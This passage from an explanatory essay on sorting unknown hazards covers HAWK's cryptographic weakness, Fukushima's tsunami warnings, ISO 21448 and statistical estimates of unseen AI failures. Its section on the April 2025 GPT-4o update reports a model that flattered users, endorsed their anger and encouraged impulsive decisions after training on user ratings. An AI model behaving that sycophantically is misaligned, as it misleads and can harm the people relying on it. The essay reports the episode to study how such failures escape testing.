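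Explanation would not have been enough to expose the weakness in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

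Anyone who treated HAWK's stated strength as settled held a mistaken known. There is no sign that the attack was an unknown known that some cryptographer had already found and not disclosed. Experts had looked hard and missed it, and a new kind of searcher found it.

The reviewers' mistake about HAWK also did little harm, because no one's signatures depended on it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). During public review, the security of a candidate standard remains an open question, however confident the reviewers become.

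### Fukushima

The main buildings of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, were 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors were at 4 metres. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The tsunami that followed wrecked the pumps and knocked out all but one of the emergency generators then in service, and three reactors melted down.

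The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had by then collected several estimates of how high a tsunami might reach.

| Date | Height | Basis | Who had it before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | TEPCO and the licensing authorities |
| February 2002 | 5.7 m | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | TEPCO; the regulator did not review it |
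| 2008 | up to 15.7 m | The government's 2002 earthquake assessment | TEPCO, including senior managers; the regulator from 7 March 2011 |
| December 2008 | more than 8.4 m | The Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | TEPCO; the regulator from 7 March 2011 |
| February 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | TEPCO |

*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that the actual tsunami was about 13 metres high just before landfall and reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level across much of the site.

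The 15.7-metre figure was based on a July 2002 assessment by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which stated that a tsunami could start anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. No tsunami was known to have started there, and *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown* reports that the company did virtually nothing about the assessment until 2008. Its engineers then took a model of the 1896 tsunami, which had struck further north, and moved its source to the trench off Fukushima.

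Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* reports that in June 2008 employees told Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit the plant. In October TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the modelling methods, and afterwards Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president, also received the results. In December the company ran the Jogan calculation. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline published after the accident, lists the question as still under consideration in March 2011. It also records that TEPCO explained the Jogan tsunami to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in 2009. But NISA received the two sets of modelling results only four days before the earthquake.

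TEPCO says the figures were too uncertain to act on. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the trial analysis had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The company also searched for sediment left by the Jogan tsunami and found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture. These are respectable scientific reasons to doubt the figures, but weaker reasons to leave a plant exposed while specialists spend years refining them. Acton and Hibbs note that TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries to higher ground or put them in watertight bunkers. Either measure would have helped against a large flood from any source, so TEPCO didn't need to wait for the dispute about the trench to be settled.

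The parliamentary investigation, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), was much harsher. It found that TEPCO had assessed tsunami risk by asking whether the risk might shut down reactors or weaken the company's position in lawsuits. NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, knew that TEPCO was putting off protective measures but gave it no specific instructions. NISA also told operators that they didn't need to consider a related danger, the loss of all power at a plant, and then asked them to write the report explaining why.

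As with Castle Bravo, which category Fukushima belongs in depends on how the risk is worded. "A magnitude 9 earthquake will strike off this coast" was close to an unknown unknown. Government seismologists had given a 99 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 in the region within thirty years, and the size of the real one surprised them. "A tsunami may rise above 10 metres here" was a known unknown inside TEPCO from 2008. The clearest unknown known was that if a tsunami reached the level of the site, it could cut off all the plant's electricity. The National Diet's commission found that TEPCO and NISA had both understood this since 2006. They could see that the plant had no protection against such a tsunami without knowing how likely one was.

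### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes what went wrong. Developers train such a model partly by rewarding the answers they prefer. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

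Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests aimed mostly at serious harms. It also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

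Expert testers also tried the model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the numbers were favourable. In May it called this the wrong decision and conceded that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed. It also promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the user comparisons looked good.

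This is an unknown known mostly in Kerwin's sense. The testers had noticed something real but had not identified it. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Whether the update was sycophantic was therefore a known unknown that the company could have tested but didn't. The user comparison was a particularly poor substitute for that test, because people tend to like flattery and a more flattering model could be expected to do better.

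The evidence is weaker than for Fukushima. OpenAI wrote the account itself and chose what to include, whereas the Japanese commission could use parliament's powers to demand documents and did so when NISA failed to hand them over. However, OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the testers' concerns, because it was embarrassing to admit that it had ignored them.

### "Nobody could have known"

Who gets blamed after an accident can depend on how people classify the hazard. People expect a company to act on what it knows and to investigate what it knows to be uncertain, but they can hardly blame it for failing to prepare for something nobody had imagined. Everyone involved therefore has a reason to call the hazard an unknown unknown, just as a weapons contractor does when explaining an overrun.

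In May 2011 a TEPCO spokesman acknowledged that the tsunami had been "outside the imagination", according to Lincoln Daily News. By then employees had been telling their managers about possible tsunamis of more than 10 metres for almost three years. The National Diet's commission believed that TEPCO was trying to avoid responsibility by blaming everything on the tsunami, which TEPCO called unexpected, and nothing on the more foreseeable earthquake.

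In his memoir, Rumsfeld called the attacks of September 11 perhaps the most horrific single unknown unknown that America had experienced. The New York Review of Books contrasted this with the intelligence brief that President Bush received on 6 August 2001 under the heading "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The brief mentioned hijackings and surveillance of federal buildings, and Rumsfeld was among the senior officials who received it. The date, targets and method were still missing, so the attack was a known unknown, which gives officials something to investigate.

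People can also deliberately avoid knowing something, which the sociologist Linsey McGoey calls strategic ignorance. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) and a later book, *The Unknowers* (2019), she argues that knowledge does not always bring power and that ignorance is often an asset. In her account, ignorance helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. It can also help them claim expertise and resources, because experts who failed to foresee a disaster can present themselves as the people best placed to explain why it was unforeseeable.

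NISA's conduct fits this well. It kept no records of its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or of its instructions to reconsider them, and it disclosed nothing about either to the public, so outsiders could not learn of them. It is less clear whether anyone at NISA intended this as protection, since an agency can fail to keep records out of habit and still find their absence convenient later.

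Real ignorance is not always an excuse. Rumsfeld told Morris that he had never read the legal memos on torture. Morris believed him, and told Wiener that it would be a kinder story if Rumsfeld had been lying. Under the related doctrine of willful blindness, American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

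### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think they had expected it. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and others asked people to estimate the chances of different outcomes of upcoming political events, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. Smithson reports that people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to the outcomes that occurred. Investigators are open to the same bias when they read old memos, and they usually start with the memos that turned out to be right.

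Acton and Hibbs think the Fukushima accident was preventable, but they acknowledge that "red flags" are much easier to spot afterwards. TEPCO's managers had to pick out the important study from a steady stream of geophysical research. Acton and Hibbs deliberately write that better practice "might", not "would", have predicted the disaster.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that nineteen of every twenty alarming calculations at a power company turn out to be wrong when reviewed. Sending each new one for review is then sensible, and an investigator who reads only the correct one will judge the managers too harshly. But TEPCO would still have faced a one-in-twenty chance that the sea could flood a nuclear plant, which is ample reason to protect the generators during the review.

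Dated documents give some protection against hindsight. One memo can refute the claim that nobody could have known about a danger, if someone wrote it before the accident and described the danger closely enough to affect a decision. To show that a particular organisation failed to use what it knew, an investigator must also establish who received the memo and whether they had the authority to act. What the recipients did next is useful evidence too, because people who commission a review or keep a result quiet have understood that it matters.

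What others did with similar information before the event is also useful evidence. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) note in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis already listed the Jogan tsunami and referred to nineteen earlier studies of it. They compare Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa, a nuclear plant further up the coast that was struck by a tsunami of about the same height on the same day. Before 2011, the estimated tsunami height for Onagawa was 13.6 metres, more than twice TEPCO's official figure, and the plant came through largely undamaged. Hindsight cannot have influenced Onagawa's engineers. The two sites face different stretches of the trench, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that designing for a tsunami of that size was possible at the time.

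By this test, TEPCO's management had the warning in 2008. OpenAI's decision-makers had one too, though it was vague. No one has produced an earlier document describing the attack on HAWK, so its reviewers can fairly say they didn't know.

The test cannot settle whether the recipients should have believed the warning, and Japanese courts have disagreed about that for years. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the government's earthquake assessment scientifically reliable and ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan had finalized the acquittal of two former executives on charges of professional negligence, Arab News (2025)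 reported. In a separate case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court did not find that ordering TEPCO to protect the plant based on the assessment would have prevented the accident.

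## Other grids for sorting what is not known

The Japanese courts disagreed about how far TEPCO's managers should have trusted an alarming estimate. The Rumsfeld matrix doesn't help with that question because it leaves out how likely a hazard is and how good the evidence for it is. Some other grids include these. Most were designed for a particular job, such as advising a government or approving a car. Another, used to sort AI benchmarks, has awareness on one axis and understanding on the other.

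### Stirling: outcomes and probabilities

A conventional risk assessment multiplies the severity of each outcome by its likelihood. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) asks whether anyone has a sound basis for either number.

| | Sound knowledge of outcomes | Disputed or missing knowledge of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound knowledge of probabilities** | **Risk:** calculate the expected harm. | **Ambiguity:** show how the answer changes with people's values and questions. |
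| **No sound knowledge of probabilities** | **Uncertainty:** work through good and bad scenarios separately. | **Ignorance:** prefer choices that people can reverse, and pursue several different ones. |

"Uncertainty" here means Knightian uncertainty. One way to decide without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. Suppose a sea wall costs $100 million and would prevent a flood costing $2 billion. If no flood comes, the regret from building is $100 million. If a flood comes, the regret from not building is $1.9 billion. Someone using this rule builds the wall without estimating the chance of a flood.

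Ambiguity describes cases where people have sound probabilities for outcomes they don't understand. This is possible, Stirling argues, because people can disagree about the meaning of outcomes that have already happened. For example, everyone may accept the figures on how often automated cars injure people and still disagree about how to weigh a pedestrian's broken leg against the freedom of a blind passenger. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling draws on work in rational choice theory to argue that in such cases science may not lead to a unique policy.

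An old puzzle about voting shows why more data may not settle a group's choice. Three councillors must choose between banning automated cars, allowing them with a safety driver and allowing them freely. Ann prefers a ban, then safety drivers, then free use. Ben prefers safety drivers, then free use, then a ban. Carla thinks safety drivers fall asleep and give false comfort, so she prefers free use, then a ban, then safety drivers. Two of the three prefer a ban to safety drivers, two prefer safety drivers to free use, and two prefer free use to a ban. Every option loses to another, so more crash data won't produce a winner unless it changes somebody's ranking.

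Stirling's main complaint is that officials treat all four conditions as risk. His evidence includes 63 studies of the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could be used to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that spread presumably comes from studying different plants in different places, but a minister who received only one study wouldn't know the spread existed. When Stirling and colleagues mapped disagreements among advisers on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" for policy, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. This is Stirling's own account of his method, so it is weak evidence that the method works, but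 it suggests that ministers can cope with more than one answer.

Stirling's "ignorance" is close to the unknown unknowns, and he puts damage to the ozone layer there because the mechanism itself was unexpected. But he describes ignorance as recognising that "we don't know what we don't know", and we can recognise this only in general terms. Unknown knowns have no cell, since Stirling sorts knowledge by how good it is and not by whether anyone uses it. He writes that the four conditions usually occur together in practice, so he doesn't expect every problem to fit one cell.

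### Wynne: outcomes that people have yet to decide

Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, separates risk, uncertainty and ignorance in a similar way, and adds indeterminacy. An outcome is indeterminate when it depends on what people will do and they have not yet settled that. A weedkiller may be safe for farm workers who wear masks and gloves. Whether they will wear them on a hot day, with a foreman in a hurry, is a fact about the farm that no toxicologist can establish in a laboratory. (The word has looser uses too: Rueter, in a university text, applies it to any information that we will not be able to know.)

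In the Rumsfeld matrix, the question about masks is a known unknown once somebody asks it. The usual response to a known unknown is research, but more research on the chemical would not help here. Using Wynne's category, a regulator would examine the conditions of use by talking to the workers to find out what they actually do, then either change those conditions or stop relying on the masks. Wynne also doesn't treat his categories as steps on a scale from small doubts to large ones. For example, a precise risk figure for the weedkiller can rest on an entirely indeterminate assumption about masks.

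### Aven: three kinds of black swan

Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for a rare, surprising event with enormous consequences. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) consider Rumsfeld's categories more fundamental. Taleb's term is also hard for engineers to use, because it covers surprises that have different causes and so need different precautions. Aven's *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) therefore splits black swans into events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events the analysts knew about but judged to have a negligible probability. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, applies this scheme to offshore platforms.

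The association gives a new type of virus as its example of an event unknown to everyone. Nobody can plan specifically for such an event, so the remedy is resilience, which includes training people to handle situations that no plan describes. The association thinks these events are fairly unlikely in the oil industry because of its long experience.

Analysts can miss a risk that others already understand, as happened with a leak on a platform. A valve was "sweating", and staff assessed the risk and decided that a replacement could wait for a later shutdown. The leaking fluid was salty water at about 120°C, which corroded the bolts holding the valve together until they broke. Specialists elsewhere in the company knew this kind of corrosion well, and it had already broken two of four bolts on the same platform, but nobody had told the people doing the assessment. Aven calls such events "unknown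 knowns". The label fits the company as a whole, but for the assessors the corrosion was an unknown unknown. The remedy is to bring the right specialists into the assessment.

For events judged negligible, the association recommends checking how much knowledge supports the low probability. Someone might assign a 50 percent probability both to heads on a coin toss and to a terrorist attack, with excellent grounds for the first figure and almost none for the second. The association would accept a calculated risk far below the limit unless the knowledge supporting it is weak, and a risk just below the limit only if that knowledge is strong. In all other cases, it calls for further protection.

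The three types overlap more than they should. The association classifies the September 11 attacks as events known to others, because the attackers knew, but adds that they could equally count as events judged negligible. It also classifies Fukushima as an event judged negligible, which fits poorly because TEPCO called the danger uncertain.

In Aven's scheme, whether an event is a surprise does depend on who is judging it. If the chance of a blowout is one in 10,000 on each platform, it is about one in 100 across a hundred platforms. A blowout will astonish the crew it happens to, but it should not surprise a regulator who watches the whole industry for decades.

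### ISO 21448: automated driving

An automated car can hurt someone even when every part of it works, for example if its camera mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without such faults, because the designers left something out of the specification or the technology isn't good enough for the road. It applies to systems ranging from emergency braking to fully driverless cars.

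The standard sorts traffic scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they would make the car behave dangerously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | **Area 1:** keep it that way when the design changes. | **Area 2:** redesign the car or restrict its use, then test. |
| **Unknown** | **Area 4:** no specific action. | **Area 3:** search, and show that what remains is rare enough. |

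Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the procedure clause by clause. In outline:

1. Engineers specify and design the system.
2. They list ways it could behave dangerously, such as braking hard for no reason. They drop a behaviour from the list only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. For the rest they set an acceptance criterion, which limits the risk that may remain.
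3. They look for weaknesses that could cause the behaviour and for conditions that could trigger it, such as low sun on a wet road.
4. If a weakness is too serious, they improve the system or restrict it, for example by barring it from driving in heavy rain. Then they go back to the beginning.
5. Once no further change seems necessary, they plan their tests and justify why those tests would show that the car meets the criterion.
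6. They test the known hazardous scenarios, on single components and on the whole car.
7. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by exploring real roads and running test fleets for long periods.
8. They review the evidence and argue for or against release.
9. After release they monitor the cars, and check whether they had estimated the remaining risk correctly.

A dangerous scenario that nobody had listed moves from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous) when a test driver encounters it. A good search therefore enlarges Area 2 at first. Redesign then shrinks it, because scenarios that the car can now handle belong in Area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Removing a thousand rare, minor hazards from Area 3 may reduce risk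 less than removing one common scenario in which the car hits a child.

Neither hazardous area ever shrinks to nothing, so the company has to argue that what remains is small enough. It evaluates the risk explicitly for known scenarios and relies on statistics for unknown ones. The standard sets no numerical limits, though according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) it suggests 16 methods for evaluating what remains. A company can justify its own limit by showing that further reductions would not be reasonable, that the car is at least as safe as comparable existing systems, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that it adds very little to the ordinary risk of dying.

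Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for nothing and so risks a collision from behind. The company compares it with human drivers. To use invented figures, suppose that a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, which is one per 2 million kilometres. The acceptance criterion A is then one needless braking per 2 million kilometres. A car that brakes needlessly at exactly that rate has a probability of e^(−Ad) of covering a distance d without doing so once. The company wants this probability to be no more than 5 percent, so that an unacceptable car would rarely pass by luck:

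d = −ln(0.05) / A ≈ 3 × 2 million = 6 million kilometres.

The test cars must cover all 6 million kilometres without braking needlessly even once. If a car does brake needlessly, the system fails, and depending on how serious the event was, the company modifies the car and starts again from zero. It can't make up for the failure by driving further, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

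The company can shorten the test because most needless braking hurts nobody. If another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to avoid a harmful collision in one out of five of those, only one needless braking in fifty causes harm. The company can then tolerate fifty times as many, which shortens the test to 120,000 kilometres. This shorter distance is valid only if both the one in ten and the one in five are right. A company that had to show that a driverless car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres would need to drive 600 million kilometres without one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

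This kind of test counts every needless braking, whatever the cause, so it puts an upper limit on the combined rate of all the scenarios nobody thought of. It also catches mistaken knowns, which the engineers had wrongly filed in Area 1. But the result holds only for driving that resembles the test. The company must argue that its routes cover the situations the car will meet, and there is no list of unknown scenarios to check the routes against. The grid's columns are also less well defined than they look. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour".

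### One hazard in every grid

Suppose a removal van with a large mirror strapped to its back stops on a main road. The designers of an automated car behind it never considered mirrors, so the car's sensors pick up the reflection of an empty road and miss the van.

| Grid | Where the mirror belongs | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld matrix | Unknown unknown for the designers. If a test driver noticed the problem and nobody passed it on, an unknown known for the company. | Looks for hazards missing from the list, and asks who might already know of some. |
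| Stirling | Ignorance. | Releases a few cars first, in a way the company can reverse, and avoids relying on one type of sensor. |
| Wynne | Ignorance, with indeterminacy about how people will load their vans. | Finds out how people really use the road, and questions what the design assumes about them. |
| Aven | Unknown to everyone, unknown only to the analysts, or judged negligible, depending on who had thought of it. | Builds in resilience, consults sensor specialists, or rechecks the reasons for dismissing it. |
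| ISO 21448 | Area 3, unknown hazardous. | Drives and simulates until the problem appears, then redesigns, or shows that all such problems together are rare enough. |

Once a test car has driven into such a mirror, how often this will happen on the road becomes a known unknown in the Rumsfeld matrix and a case of uncertainty in Stirling's, and the scenario moves to Area 2 in the standard. In Aven's scheme, a later crash of this kind would be a black swan only if the company had judged it negligible.

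The grids differ more in what they lead engineers to do. An engineer using Aven's scheme or the Rumsfeld matrix would start by asking other people, because specialists in laser sensors may have known about mirrors for years, and asking them is much cheaper than driving 6 million kilometres to find out. An engineer following ISO 21448 has to do the driving anyway, since conversations can't show that the remaining hazards are rare.

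Stirling argues that probabilities don't apply under ignorance, whereas the standard calls for statistical evidence about scenarios nobody has imagined. The standard seems right as long as conditions stay the same. If test cars have covered a very long distance on ordinary roads without harm, harm on those roads is probably rare, whatever its causes. Stirling's objection matters when conditions change. If removal firms start carrying mirrors differently, or the company sends its cars to a city with mirrored buildings, engineers can infer little from the old figure. An engineer who accepts both points would do the test and still release the cars gradually.

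### What the Rumsfeld matrix leaves out

The matrix does not show severity or probability. "Will a mirror confuse the parking sensor?" and "Will a mirror confuse the car at 100 kilometres an hour?" are both known unknowns, so a company with money for one investigation cannot use the matrix to choose between them. A common trivial problem and a rare fatal one can also both be known knowns.

The four cells have no place for disagreement about values either. People who disagree about how much weight to give a broken leg may not be ignorant of anything, so arguably their disagreement doesn't belong there. But a committee that has only those cells may file it as a known unknown and commission another study, which cannot settle the dispute. With Stirling's ambiguity cell, the committee could at least see that it has a choice to make.

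The matrix also leaves out who gets hurt. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure concerns who or what could be harmed, and vulnerability concerns how easily. Emergency braking mostly protects the occupants of the car fitted with it and whoever is in front. When the car brakes without cause, the harm falls largely on the driver behind, who never chose the system, and a motorcyclist in that position is far more vulnerable than a lorry driver. ISO 21448 doesn't solve this problem. A company that argues its system prevents more harm than it causes is weighing benefits to some people against injuries to others.

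Considering exposure and vulnerability is especially useful for unknown hazards, because people can often reduce both without knowing what the hazard is. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour will do less damage than one travelling at 60 when it hits something unexpected, such as a mirror or a runaway horse.

Defenders of the matrix can answer that it is a way to start a search and was never meant to rank risks. Severity and probability ratings apply to risks already on a list, while the matrix helps people notice that the list is incomplete. Asking for scores too early may even do harm, since people tend to drop whatever they cannot score. Stirling similarly defends his own matrix as a heuristic and not a taxonomy. The usual grid of probability against severity also has faults. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that it often shows a single typical consequence for each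 event, so that "bus accident" appears as a few injuries although a bus accident can kill many people. The grid also doesn't show whether the figures rest on good knowledge or on guesswork.

This is a good defence of using the matrix in the first hour of a safety meeting, but it fails once the meeting has to decide what to spend money on, because people then need the missing information. The defence also assumes that a team with the four headings finds more hazards than a team with a blank sheet of paper. That is plausible, particularly for unknown knowns, which few people would think to ask about unprompted. But a team can't tell from the headings where to look for an unknown unknown, or how many might be left.

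## How unknown hazards are searched for and estimated

A safety team can search for unknown unknowns without knowing what it will find, as customs officers do when they open suitcases. Companies pay people to do this, and some AI developers have publicly promised to do it. The team cannot list its own unknown unknowns, because writing a hazard down makes it a known unknown. The important question is how many of the missing hazards a better search would find.

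Kim divides unidentified risks by the reason people failed to identify them. The knowledge may not exist yet, the people concerned may lack access to it, or they may have it and ignore it. A risk is unimaginable only if the knowledge doesn't exist. Kim looked for such risks in Hurricane Katrina, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima accident, and found none. Before the oil spill, for instance, managers rushed to complete the well despite several signs of danger.

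Investigators had already studied these disasters in detail, though, and in hindsight it is easy to find somebody who knew of the danger. The damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer is a better candidate for an unimaginable risk. Refrigerator engineers meeting in 1930 could not have identified it, because nobody yet knew what chlorine does in the stratosphere. A search mostly finds hazards that people could have worked out from existing knowledge.

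### Guide words, premortems and the risk radar

Engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for chemical plants in the 1960s. A short list of guide words prompts the team doing the study to ask questions they would not otherwise think of.

1. The team, which includes designers and operators, divides the plant into small sections, such as one pipe.
2. They state what the section should do, for example carry 50 litres of cooling water a minute to a reactor.
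3. They combine each guide word with a property such as flow or temperature, which gives a deviation from that intention.
4. For each deviation that could really happen, they ask what might cause it, what harm would follow and what already protects against it.
5. They record any action needed and who will take it, then go on to the next guide word.

| Guide word | Deviation in the cooling pipe | Possible cause |
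|---|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the reactor. | The pump fails. |
| Less | Too little water arrives. | Scale narrows the pipe. |
| Reverse | Chemicals flow back into the water supply. | Pressure in the water main drops. |
| As well as | The water carries something else. | Rust breaks loose. |
| Other than | A different liquid arrives. | Someone connects the wrong hose. |

Few people would think of chemicals flowing backwards into the water main unless "reverse" was on the list of guide words. But the guide words only produce deviations, and the team has to work out the consequences from what it knows. A HAZOP of Midgley's refrigerator would have covered a leaking pipe, but the team would have judged the gas harmless. Examining a plant one section at a time also makes it easy to miss hazards that arise from two sections interacting.

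A premortem needs less preparation. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader asks the team to imagine that a year has passed and their project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, someone who would hesitate to criticise a popular plan can look clever by explaining its failure. Premortems are therefore probably best at bringing out unknown knowns, like the vague doubts of the people who tested the GPT-4o update. In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. That supports the instruction to imagine a definite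 failure, although a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily a better one.

HAZOPs and premortems both take place in a meeting room. Marshall, Ojiako and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation*, think that too much risk identification is desk work, and want organisations to learn from military intelligence. Their "risk radar" works roughly as follows:

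1. Managers point the radar by deciding which gaps in their knowledge matter most and where a new threat would probably come from.
2. Staff collect information close to the threat. They might win the trust of hackers and join their private online conversations, or hire a former cyber-criminal.
3. They rate the reliability of each source separately from the credibility of what it told them, since an honest source can pass on a false rumour.
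4. They compare the facts with theories about what an attacker might want, and rehearse attacks by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
5. They send the results to whoever can use them, without first squeezing everything into the format of a risk register.

Marshall and colleagues propose a theory but do not test it. They also restrict it to threats from people with hostile or competitive aims, so it would not have helped with the corroded bolts on the oil platform. Such people have good reason to lie when questioned. Marshall and colleagues accept that getting closer to them brings legal and ethical dangers, which may at some point outweigh the value of the information.

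### Estimating what testers have missed

A team that finds thirty hazards by any of these methods still doesn't know whether it has missed two or two hundred. Statisticians met the same problem when they tried to estimate how many species a naturalist had failed to catch. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked the same question about Shakespeare's vocabulary in 1976, treating each different word as a species. They concluded that his known works were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words that he never used in them.

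The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of the kinds of event not yet seen in a sample. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

Testers can estimate how often an AI model will show a new kind of failure by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. For example, they might read 10,000 conversations, each with at most one failure, and find 12 kinds that appear exactly once. Only the 12 conversations containing those kinds would have shown a new kind of failure to someone who had read the other 9,999. The next conversation should show the testers a new kind about as often, or about 0.12 percent of the time.

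The algebra gives the same answer. Let n be the number of conversations and p the probability that a conversation shows a given kind of failure.

- The chance that this kind is missing from all n conversations is (1 − p)^n, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^n to the missing mass.
- The chance that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The two results differ only by one in the exponent. Summed over all kinds, the Good-Turing estimate therefore equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample with one fewer conversation. *Forking* (2026) also gives this identity. With 10,000 conversations, the difference made by removing one is negligible.

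If the model then has ten million conversations a day, about 12,000 of them will show a kind of failure that the testers never saw, though many of those may be repeats of the same few kinds. This figure is rough. A standard approximation for large samples, which also uses the number of kinds seen twice (6 in this example), gives a 95 percent range of about 2,400 to 21,600 a day. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. With 10,000 conversations, it ensures only that the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth in 95 percent of samples, which is too loose to be useful for a rate of 0.12 percent.

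Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same fraction to decide when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true missing mass averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 47 percent of the samples. They suggest adding a separate allowance for sampling error.

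Anne Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds. It divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice:

12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds.

To see why, suppose that all kinds are equally rare and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives 1, the term for unseen kinds. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is higher than the formula gives, so the formula is a lower bound.

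The number of kinds matters to whoever has to fix them. A missing mass of 0.12 percent could be made up of 12 kinds that each appear about once in 10,000 conversations, or 1,200 kinds that each appear about once in a million.

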